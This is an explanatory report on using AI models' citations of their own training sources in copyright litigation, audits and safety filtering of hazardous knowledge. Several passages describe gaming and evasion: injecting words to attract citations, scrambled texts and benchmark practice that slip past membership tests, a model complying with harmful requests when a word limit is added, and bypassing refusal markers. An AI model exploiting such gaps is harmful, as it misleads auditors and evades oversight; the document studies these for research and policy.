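In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors lost on fair use although Meta had taken their books from pirate sites. The plaintiffs had no evidence that Meta's Llama models reproduced their wording or had reduced their sales, and an accurate citation from Llama would not have shown either. Contreras (2026), in *AI Copyright Litigation Update*, reads the ruling narrowly, because the judge thought that training on protected works without permission would usually not be fair use but that these plaintiffs had presented too little evidence.

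In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, ROSS had built a legal search tool using 25,000 memoranda that a consultant wrote by paraphrasing headnotes, the short case summaries in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The court found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes. A model trained on the memoranda that reported its sources accurately would have named the memoranda, and Thomson Reuters would still have had to trace them back to its own text.

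| Case | Evidence of copying | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times v. OpenAI | Matching outputs, dataset descriptions, internal messages | Awaiting a ruling on summary judgment (a decision without a trial) on 2 November 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Lyrics produced from simple prompts | GEMA won in November 2025; OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court |
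| GEMA v. Suno | Suno's admission, as GEMA describes it, and matching music | GEMA won in 2026; Suno is considering an appeal |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books downloaded from pirate sites | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Books downloaded from pirate sites | Meta won on fair use in June 2025; trial on other issues scheduled as of July 2026 |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | Memoranda compared with headnotes | Court rejected fair use; appeal argued in June 2026 |

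None of these rulings rested on a chatbot's own statement about its training data. The rules of evidence would govern how an American court treats such a statement.

### Would a judge let a jury hear it?

Suppose a novelist testifies, "I asked the chatbot whether it had been trained on my book, and it said yes." If a person had given that answer outside court, the developer could object that it was *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so a chatbot's answer isn't hearsay.

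Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, written for the committee that drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, takes the same view of AI output in general. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract of an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He proposes a "hearsay solution" in the article's title.

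Even if a court treated chatbot answers as hearsay, it might still admit the novelist's evidence. The hearsay rule does not cover an opposing party's own statements, and she could argue that OpenAI's chatbot speaks for OpenAI. The company would reply that it never approved the sentence, which its model generated by predicting text. The Munich ruling doesn't resolve this, because the judges held OpenAI responsible for reproducing lyrics, not for the truth of whatever its chatbot writes.

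The committee has proposed a different remedy, a new Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The existing Rule 702 allows expert testimony only if it will help the jury, is based on enough facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Rule 707 would apply the same conditions to AI output offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. It would probably cover a model's report of its sources, since a person would surely need expertise to say which of several billion documents had produced an answer.

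The draft published for comment in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. Many commenters found this too broad. The revised draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system works.

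The proposal has since stalled. The committee declined to advance it in May 2026, and the committee above it sent it back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In October, invited experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

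Even if the rule never takes effect, the draft's explanatory note is a good guide to what a careful judge would want to know. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case. Courts should usually exclude output that nobody can explain unless validation studies show a low rate of error. Researchers have tested trained citation only on models and collections far smaller than those behind a commercial chatbot, and most of the citations in those tests were wrong.

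Judges would also consider what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. A chatbot may answer differently each time, and a claimant who gets one yes after fifty attempts has a much weaker case than one who gets it every time. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed court rules that would address part of this problem. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that a party offering AI-generated evidence would have to disclose the system, its training methods and the prompts.

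The note mentions evaluation by bodies independent of the developer, but independence from the claimants matters too. In the Times case, OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded a key study without disclosing it. By OpenAI's account, the court agreed and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

Authors would have the most trouble meeting these requirements. The party offering the evidence has to show that it is reliable, and that would usually be the author. But the developer holds the model, the training data and any test results, so an author would probably have to obtain the developer's validation records before a judge let the jury see the model's output.

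This is much less of a problem if the model can cite only titles from a labelled collection. If such a model cites *Harbour Notes*, the title must be on the developer's list, even if the citation is wrong for that answer. The author can then ask for the list and the text behind the title, which are better evidence than the citation that the work is in the collection. But if the developer has labelled only part of its training data, a work missing from the list may still have been used in training.

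### When the model names the wrong publisher

A model's report of its source can also harm the publisher it names. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, publishers including Forbes, The Atlantic and The Guardian sued Cohere, whose Command models use retrieved documents to answer questions. According to Mishcon de Reya, the complaint lists more than 4,000 articles that Cohere allegedly copied and gives examples of articles that its models invented and presented as the publishers' work. The publishers claim that these invented articles amount to trademark infringement and false designation of origin, which both concern confusion about who is behind a product.

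Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claims about outputs, arguing that no real customer would use its products to infringe the publishers' rights and that the publishers had constructed the examples themselves. As of August 2025, Mishcon de Reya's tracker listed no decision on that request.

Similar claims against OpenAI have had mixed results. The Times's exhibit includes false information that GPT-4 attributed to the newspaper. In March 2025 the judge allowed the Daily News and its fellow plaintiffs to pursue claims of trademark dilution, the weakening of a famous name. OpenAI reports that the court later dismissed some of the trademark allegations by another publisher, Ziff Davis.

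Restricting a model to real titles would prevent invented Guardian articles, but the model could still cite a real article for a claim it doesn't support. Trademark law may be a poor fit for such mistakes, because a reader who sees The Guardian cited for a false claim may be misled about what the newspaper reported but is unlikely to think that it wrote the chatbot's answer. Still, a developer that shows a source with every answer is open to complaints that it would avoid by showing none.

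### Paying authors by citation

Some proposals would use attribution to divide royalties, and the easiest way to do that is to count citations. Suppose a developer sets aside £1 for each of 1,000 answers about when the Velmouth lighthouse opened. The pamphlet, the almanac and the town history all state the year, and the model could have learned it from any of them. It cites the pamphlet 300 times. The other 700 times, it cites a tourist brochure that describes the town but doesn't give the year and has no effect on the answer. Counting citations would allocate £700 to the brochure, £300 to the pamphlet and nothing to the almanac or the town history. The accuracy of current trained citations is close to the 30% in this example.

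| Document | Paid by citation count | Paid by removal test | Paid by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harbour Notes* | £300 | £0 | £333 |
| Shipping almanac | £0 | £0 | £333 |
| Town history | £0 | £0 | £333 |
| Tourist brochure | £700 | £0 | £0 |

Nobody is paid under the removal test, while the Shapley value divides the money equally among the three documents that state the year. Paying by citation count gives most of the money to the brochure, which contributed nothing. More accurate citations would stop the payments to the brochure, but the model could still cite the pamphlet every time and leave the other two authors with nothing. Both mistakes come from rewarding documents that support the answer, or appear to, when the money is meant for documents that contributed to it.

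Measuring contribution is hard, as Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, illustrate. They combine a score for the quality of the text with three estimates of what a data source adds: the loss in performance when they train without it, an influence function, and a Shapley value averaged over 64 random orders. The price they propose is

P = p × n × (1 + βV),

where p is a base price per token, n is the length of the source in tokens, V is the combined score between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the score matters. With β at zero, the scheme pays for length alone. Even with a higher β, a source that contributed nothing would still earn the base price, so the formula pays partly for membership.

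The estimates come from a very simple classifier used in place of the language model, because retraining a real one for every combination of sources would cost too much. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking of sources may not carry over to a large model. In several of their small tests, sources with higher influence scores tended to have less measured benefit. A publisher would have good reason to dispute a payment calculated this way.

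Actual payments have so far relied on simpler measures. Dunning and Bepko put the Anthropic settlement at roughly $3,000 a book, regardless of how much the book contributed to Claude, and the news publishers suing OpenAI want damages for each article. Both approaches require a reliable list of copied works but no estimate of each work's influence. Citation counts make more sense for assistants that search the web, because a citation there records that the assistant pointed a reader to a publisher's page. But publishers could try to game the count. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, pasting a few words into an unrelated part of the retrieved text was sometimes enough to attract the citation.

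### A lead for the court or an unreliable statement?

The case for using a model's source reports in court is strongest at the start of a lawsuit, when a claimant who can't see the training data has to give the court some reason to believe it includes her work. American courts can order a defendant to hand over relevant material if the burden is proportionate, and the claimant can support her request with evidence that wouldn't be admissible at trial. Where no statute already requires developers to disclose their training data, a model's citation of her book might help her get an order to search that data.

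Developers can reasonably object that a model's citation is weak evidence. Anyone can ask a chatbot whether it has read a book, and it may say yes because the question is leading. Models also invent many of the references they give. If a citation were enough to gain access to a developer's files, any author could get one in a few minutes. A developer can also shape what its model says about its sources, so a judge who relied on these reports would be relying partly on the defendant.

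A court can match the scope of a disclosure order to the strength of the lead. A reference produced by prompting the model justifies very little on its own. Output that closely matches the claimant's text, or a citation from a model restricted to a fixed list of titles, is a good reason to order a search of the training data for the claimant's work. If the developer has an index like OLMoTrace's, the search takes seconds and reveals nothing about anyone else's documents, whereas handing over 20 million conversations takes months of argument and affects people unconnected to the case.

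A developer should not be able to defend itself by pointing out that its model doesn't cite an author's book. Even models trained to cite usually fail to name the right source, so a missing citation is almost no evidence that the developer left the book out of the training data.

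## Can an auditor learn what is in a dataset by asking the model?

An auditor of a training dataset usually wants to know whether the developer copied books or articles without a licence, used personal data, or let test questions leak into training. AI researchers raised the same concerns in a brief supporting a Californian disclosure law, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Each concern first raises a question of membership, meaning whether particular material was in the dataset. The model can't establish whether the developer had a licence, because a licensed copy of a novel and a pirated copy contain the same words and change the model's weights in the same way.

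A citing model is poorly suited to membership questions because it takes a question and returns a title, while an auditor has a document and wants to know whether it is in the dataset. The auditor can get around this by asking questions that only the document answers and checking whether the model cites it, but the model can only name documents that the developer labelled. If the developer labelled only Wikipedia, the model will never cite a pirated novel it was trained on.

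Constrained decoding limits citations to titles on the developer's list, so even a guessed title will be real. An auditor therefore learns little from a citation that they couldn't learn from the list.

A missing citation is even weaker evidence. Suppose the auditor thinks there is an even chance that the training data include *Harbour Notes*, and that a model trained on it would cite it 30 percent of the time, roughly the recall of the models Huang and colleagues trained. If the model answers one question about the pamphlet without citing it, the chance that the data include it falls only from 50 to 41 percent. Ten such answers would lower it to 3 percent if the questions were independent tests, but they aren't, because a model that never linked the pamphlet to its title will probably fail all ten.

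### How many "yes" answers are true?

The auditor could instead take a long list of documents and ask the model about each one, "Was this in your training data?" Suppose 1 percent of her 10,000 documents are in the data, and the model answers yes for 60 percent of those (the hit rate) and for 5 percent of the rest (the false-alarm rate).

- Of the 100 documents in the data, the model says yes to 60.
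- Of the 9,900 others, it says yes to 495.
- The auditor therefore gets 555 yes answers, of which 60, or about 11 percent, are true.

The general formula is

share of yes answers that are true = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of candidates in the data, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The false alarms outnumber the hits here because there are 99 times as many documents outside the data as in it. For half of the yes answers to be true, the model would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6 percent.

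The "no" answers are right much more often, 99.6 percent of the time. But an auditor who assumed that no document was in the data would be right 99 percent of the time without asking the model, and the model's answers still miss 40 of the 100 documents she is looking for.

The 60 and 5 percent rates are invented. The table also applies the formula to the 3.8 percent hit rate and 1 percent false-alarm rate that Banaei and colleagues measured for the statistical test in their OLMo 2 experiment.

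| Share of candidates in the data | True "yes" answers, invented rates | True detections, OLMo 2 test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 11% | 4% |
| 5% | 39% | 17% |
| 50% | 92% | 79% |

So a yes from the model is much stronger evidence when the auditor already has reason to suspect that the document is in the dataset. The case of an author whose book was in a pirate library that the developer is known to have downloaded falls near the bottom of the table. That of a regulator who screens a national library's catalogue falls near the top, and most of the resulting accusations would be false.

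### Looking for traces in a model's predictions

*Membership inference* doesn't rely on the model's own account. It uses the fact that training makes a text more predictable to the model. In its most effective common form, it works as follows:

1. The auditor runs the document through the model and records the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. She needs the model's weights, or an interface that returns these probabilities. A chat window that returns only text is not enough.
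2. She averages the logarithms of these probabilities to get a score. A high score means that the model found the text predictable.
3. Some texts are predictable to any model, so she subtracts the score that a *reference model*, which did not train on the document, gives to the same text.
4. She scores other documents that she knows were not in the data, and sets a threshold that only 1 percent of them exceed.
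5. She counts the document as a member if its score is above the threshold.

Researchers often summarise such a test by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The result depends heavily on the reference model. Banaei and colleagues had an ideal reference, the official OLMo 2 run, and also tried ones that an outsider might obtain.

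| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 0.57 | Not reported |
| Published checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the final stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| A rerun of the same recipe with the data in a different order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The official run without the inserted documents | 0.77 | 13 |

The first row would usually apply to an auditor of a commercial model, because few companies publish an earlier checkpoint and fewer publish a training recipe that others could rerun.

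With a separate threshold for each source and the ideal reference, the test caught 52 percent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. It caught more papers when they were repeated. At a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, it caught 6 percent of papers inserted once, 14 percent of those inserted twice, 41 percent of those inserted four times and 79 percent of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough, since each comes from only about 100 pairs. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left 89 percent of the average effect in place, so a developer can't count on them to prevent detection.

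The format of the text also matters. When the researchers inserted a paper's LaTeX source (the code used to typeset it) and then scored text extracted from the PDF, they found only about a third of the effect. An auditor with a scanned book may therefore miss a copy that the developer took from an e-book.

### Memory or fame?

Nik Khah compared two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and concluded that ordinary sentences leave at most a faint trace. He took 747 sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six famous novels and counted their copies in each family's training data. The counts often differ. For example, one sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo's data and about ten times in Pythia's.

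He then ran each sentence through an OLMo model and a Pythia model of similar size. If copies in the training data have a detectable effect, the family that trained on more copies of a sentence should predict it better. Comparing the models on the same sentence cancels out most of what makes some sentences easier to predict than others. He compared sentences only within the same novel, because one family might predict Melville's prose better in general.

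Extra copies were only weakly related to difficulty. The rank correlation was −0.084 for the two models with about 7 billion weights, where copy counts explained less than 1 percent of the variation. It was −0.065 for the models with 12 and 13 billion weights, which could be chance (p = 0.067). A perfect inverse relation would be −1.

A simple test that used only OLMo 2 1B's predictions, without a reference model, had an AUC of 0.60 on ordinary sentences and 0.83 on twelve famous lines, which had a median of 1,192 copies. Famous lines are common in both training sets, so we can't use their counts to separate the effect of copies from the effect of fame. A model may find "It is a truth universally acknowledged" easy to predict because it trained on the sentence thousands of times, or partly because other writers imitate and discuss it.

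Nik Khah also found that the choice of non-members can make a poor test look good. Non-members are often made by changing a word in a real sentence. The models preferred the original in more than 90 percent of pairs, and by about the same margin whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times, so they were responding to the author's better choice of word. When he compared the twelve famous lines with newly written modern prose instead of edited versions, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94, although the lines and the model were the same.

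These results seem to conflict with the OLMo 2 experiment, where eight copies were enough to detect most papers. The length of the text tested probably explains much of the difference. When Banaei and colleagues scored only the first 16 tokens of a paper, the AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the first 4,096. They also had an almost identical reference model, while Nik Khah had to compare two model families that differ in many ways. An auditor should therefore test whole chapters rather than single lines, and give little weight to a high score on a famous passage.

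Membership tests may miss leaked benchmark questions. In reinforcement learning, a model can practise a benchmark question and earn a reward for the right answer without ever training to predict the published solution. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, contaminated a model's training in this way and found that its behaviour on the leaked questions could change without a matching rise in the signals that membership tests measure. A developer could therefore pass a membership test even though its model had practised on the benchmark.

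### When a model completes text it never trained on

Someone with only a chat window can try a *completion test* by giving the model the first half of a passage and checking whether it writes the second half word for word. A long match is unlikely to be luck, so it is much better evidence than a yes to a direct question about the training data, but it doesn't prove that the data contained that exact passage.

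*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes a direct test by researchers at Google and Stanford. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and looked for 50-token passages that a model could complete when given the first half. They found 151,598 such passages for the model with 1.6 billion weights. They then deleted these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40 percent of them.

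That figure comes from the weakest filter, which removed only exact copies of all 50 tokens. A copy that differed by one comma stayed in the data. When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1 percent of the passages, and many of those were patterns anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. They searched the data for near-copies of a few randomly chosen passages that the model could still complete, and found some every time.

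Most of the surviving passages probably came from slightly different copies, so the 40 percent figure doesn't mean that models often reinvent passages on their own. The difference between exact and near copies rarely matters to an author, since a copy with a changed comma is still a copy of her work. It matters more to an auditor checking a developer's claim to have removed a text, because a search for exact matches could find none while the model still recites the text.

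A developer could also exploit the gap on purpose. The researchers fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 scrambled versions of a New York Times excerpt and other recent texts, replacing many of the words with random ones or randomly changing the case of letters. No version shared a long run of tokens with the original, but several models learned to produce the original almost word for word. Larger models generally did so more easily.

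### What developers have to publish

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data, which could spare an auditor some of this work. Under Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The duty covers every stage of training and applies to open-source models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

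- the large public datasets, by name
- the web crawlers that the provider used, when they collected data, and the most important sites, defined as the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content (small companies may list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains)
- whether the provider trained on its users' data or on text generated by other models
- the total amount of data of each type, such as text or images, chosen from three very broad ranges.

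Providers don't have to list individual works, and they can describe licensed data and most private datasets in general terms. A novelist could learn that a developer scraped a particular site, but not whether the developer used her novel. An accurate summary can omit a small site that falls outside the top 10 percent.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the training data include a particular work.

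Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Their search ended almost seven months before enforcement began, so the number has probably risen.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, developers must state the sources, owners and approximate size of their datasets, when the data were collected, whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and whether the datasets include personal information or copyrighted material. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their statements. The law has no enforcement provision, so the state's attorney general would have to sue under a general unfair competition law. *Can California force AI companies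 to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator might learn of a dataset and a collection period to check, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025 to block the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* summarises its arguments that the law forces the company to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, destroys the value of trade secrets, and is too vague. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown what was distinctive about its own.

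The company appealed. The judges appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, and the law remained in force. The free speech argument has the widest reach, because a broad ruling for the company could weaken other laws that require AI developers to disclose information.

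### Checking a disclosure by sampling

Neither law gives outsiders a way to verify what a developer publishes. A copyright case involving Meta shows why they need one. Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told its lawyer the idea that it had used only nine seemed "rather fanciful".

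An auditor could use source reports to test a developer's claim that it trained only on the magazine issues it listed. She would draw articles at random from the unlisted issues and pair each one with an article that the magazine commissioned but never published. She would ask the model, in the same words each time, whether it trained on each article, then compare the number of yes answers for the two groups. The model can't have trained on the unpublished articles, so its yes answers to them measure the false-alarm rate.

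With the invented rates above, asking about a dozen articles of each kind would usually reveal that the developer had used the whole run of the magazine. But if only 1 percent of the unlisted articles were in the data, the model would answer yes to 5.55 percent of them and 5 percent of the unpublished ones. The auditor would need about 20,000 of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Sampling can therefore detect a large omission but not a handful of missing works.

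The unpublished articles have to closely resemble the published ones. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers with StackExchange posts, none of which were in the training data, and their test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 percent of the time. The model had trained on other scientific papers, which made all such papers more predictable. An auditor who compared magazine articles with blog posts could make the same mistake. Articles published after the developer stopped collecting data could replace the unpublished ones, but they may differ in subject and vocabulary.

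Even a clear result contradicts only some kinds of disclosure. A European summary may be correct even if it omits a small magazine's website that the model evidently trained on, since the site may fall below the 10 percent cut-off. A stated collection period is easier to test. If a developer says it stopped collecting data in June, but the model can describe events from September with web search switched off, the statement is wrong or incomplete, regardless of which page the model learned them from.

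A regulator with access to token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint would learn more from membership inference on a sample than from questioning the model, because membership inference measures small changes that a yes or no answer hides. A regulator who can get the developer to search its own data needs neither method. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site that the summary leaves out, but this is voluntary. If a developer refuses, a sampled source report may be the only evidence a rightsholder can collect herself. That report is evidence only if the model's yes answers distinguish published articles from unpublished ones, and no one has yet shown that they do for a commercial model.

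## Can a model's citations locate the sources of dangerous knowledge?

A developer that wants to keep a model from helping someone make a weapon needs to find the training documents that would teach the model how. Removing them before training is called *pretraining data filtering*. If the finished model still has dangerous knowledge, tracing that knowledge to its source shows which documents the filter missed. The developer can also try *unlearning*, which is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning requires examples of the text to remove.

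Unlike an author or an outside auditor, a developer can also use every attribution method that doesn't rely on the model's own reports. For tracing dangerous knowledge, the model's reports are useful only if they find documents that the other methods miss, or find them with less work.

### Filtering before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. To avoid handling real weapons knowledge, they measured a harmless proxy for it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological threats.

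Their filter works in three steps:

1. A language model picks out technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the proxy subjects. A second pass drops terms that aren't specific enough, leaving 6,178.
2. Software flags every training document that contains at least two of the terms. It flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove.

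The strictest version skips the third step and removes every flagged document. In one test, the keyword list flagged 98 percent of the proxy documents, but 56 percent of all the documents it flagged were harmless. The whole procedure increased training computation by less than 1 percent.

The table gives scores in percent. In the second test, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, which makes guessing harder. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on both proxy tests.

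| Training data | Proxy questions, multiple choice | Proxy questions, answers rated separately | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering therefore removed most of the measurable proxy knowledge and left general ability about the same. The filtered models also resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of proxy text, over ten times more than models with safeguards added only after training.

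O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not much training in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Their models are also small and weaker than other open models of the same size, and multiple-choice questions about proxy facts don't show whether a model could help with a real project. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using text that a user supplies, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper.

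### Why filters miss documents

Filtering training data relies on labels, which are often wrong. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents, and that larger models can learn from fewer examples. In one experiment, they tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish by removing the Spanish half of a collection of children's stories. The filter became much less effective when a small share of the Spanish text remained.

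Their alternative reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, lets the labelled documents change only that part, and deletes it after training. It doesn't require finding every document, because unlabelled documents on the subject also mostly change the reserved part. When they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method slowed learning of everything else by 6 percent. If it works at larger scale, developers will have less need to trace every source.

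A broader filter catches more documents but also removes useful text. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, filtered a collection of coronavirus papers with three lists of terms. The shortest list removed 0.46 percent of the collection and the longest removed 70.40 percent.

Even a classifier with perfect labels would miss some sources, because it judges what a text is about, not what a model learns from it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from English web pages containing a few French phrases. They therefore filter individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to match their largest token-filtered model on medical text. When they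 removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

Some text improves a model's dangerous abilities without containing any dangerous knowledge, and Rathi and Radford expect their classifier to miss it. They suggest filtering by measured influence as a possible remedy.

### Tracing hazardous knowledge from outside

The closest thing to such a filter so far is an experiment by Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution. They fine-tuned the strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on 130 million tokens, 85 percent of them from the WMDP collection of proxy papers. They then scored every token by how much it had helped the model answer the WMDP-Bio questions.

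The scoring method, MAGIC, saves the model's state at points during training. It then works backwards through the run to calculate how giving each token slightly more or less weight would have changed the result. To check the scores, the researchers retrained the model without the 10 percent of tokens with the highest scores. The model's loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 percent.

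This is good evidence that the method found tokens the model had learned from, because the researchers retrained the model to check. The 21-fold gap is less impressive than it looks, since random removal had almost no effect and a rise in loss doesn't show how many more questions the model got wrong. A larger limit is that the experiment ranked tokens within a collection assembled by experts, where most of the text was already known to be relevant, whereas a developer has to find a few relevant documents among billions.

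Moving to a full corpus would reduce accuracy. In a separate test on GPT-2, MAGIC's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the results of retraining. TrackStar, which the same library recommends for very large datasets, reached 0.18. Like the best method in dattri-LLM, MAGIC needs records of the training run.

### Harmful behaviour is a different problem

Harmful behavior and dangerous knowledge have different sources in the training data, so a method that traces one may not trace the other. A model can write insults on request even if it has learned no dangerous facts, and it can refuse to share dangerous facts it has learned.

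Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B. After tuning on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model refused harmful requests but began sometimes to comply when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

The researchers fed the model a harmful and a harmless answer to the same prompt and recorded the difference in its internal values. They averaged this difference over 150 prompts to get a *probe*, then calculated the same kind of difference for each training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the probe. Many of the top pairs were mislabelled, with compliance with a harmful request marked as better than refusal.

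The researchers retrained the model several times to test the ranking. The original model gave harmful answers to 7.63 percent of the test prompts. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs cut that rate to 2.86 percent, while removing 30,000 random pairs cut it to 6.67 percent. Swapping the labels on the top-ranked pairs cut it to 1.66 percent but made the model worse at maths. The ranking cost about $30 in computing. A method based on gradients cost $320 but did better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs.

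Twenty language models had written the answers in the pairs. Removing every pair whose preferred answer came from the four most suspect models cut the harmful rate to as little as 1.17 percent. Knowing which broad source was suspect was therefore more useful here than having a list of individual examples. The study covers one behaviour in one family of models.

Trained citation links facts to titles, so it is poorly suited to tracing the sources of behaviour, such as a tendency to comply with harmful requests. A model might cite a chemistry paper for the content of a harmful answer, even though it complied because of a set of mislabelled training pairs.

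Filtering seems to have a similar limit. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can show without any special knowledge. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

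### Why citations fit this job badly

The strongest objection is that dangerous knowledge may not come from a single document. A model can combine a general textbook, a manual for common laboratory equipment and a review article into an answer that none of them contains. Even if the model cited all three correctly, the developer wouldn't want to remove them from the training data, because biology students and doctors need models trained on them. And when one document does state the dangerous fact, others may state it too.

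Safety training also teaches models to decline dangerous questions, and a model that declines to answer cites no sources. An outsider can't tell from a refusal whether the model is withholding the answer or doesn't know it. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models that had never learned medicine were easier to train to refuse medical questions, and refused them about twice as often as a model that had.

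Testers can distinguish refusal from lack of knowledge by measuring the two separately, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) does, or by removing the refusals. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes tests on candidate versions of an open model and on copies altered so that they no longer refused. Neither the candidates nor the altered copies gave useful help with military or other dual-use questions, which suggests that the original model lacked the knowledge, at least on the cases tested.

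A developer could build this kind of access in from the start. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to refuse hazardous questions unless the developer's software has inserted a special marker. The same method could make citations available to staff but not to the public. The paper acknowledges that someone might bypass the marker.

That risk is greater for a model that also cites its sources. Someone who got past the refusals would get both an answer and a reading list. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed, but a citing model could name many such documents. They also argue that getting good data may be the main obstacle for someone trying to teach a filtered model dangerous knowledge, since building the WMDP collections and questions cost more than $200,000. A model that named the most relevant documents would lower that cost. An attacker could also paste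 the named documents into a prompt, which is the attack that filtering fails to stop.

Most of these documents are probably public, and a determined person could find them with a search engine. But picking the useful papers out of millions takes expertise, and a model that cites them would supply some of it.

Training a model to cite hazardous documents adds to the danger. With active indexing, developers would have to write a large study guide to those documents and train the model on it. In the variant by Khalifa and colleagues where the model recites the source before naming it, each answer would include part of the dangerous document.

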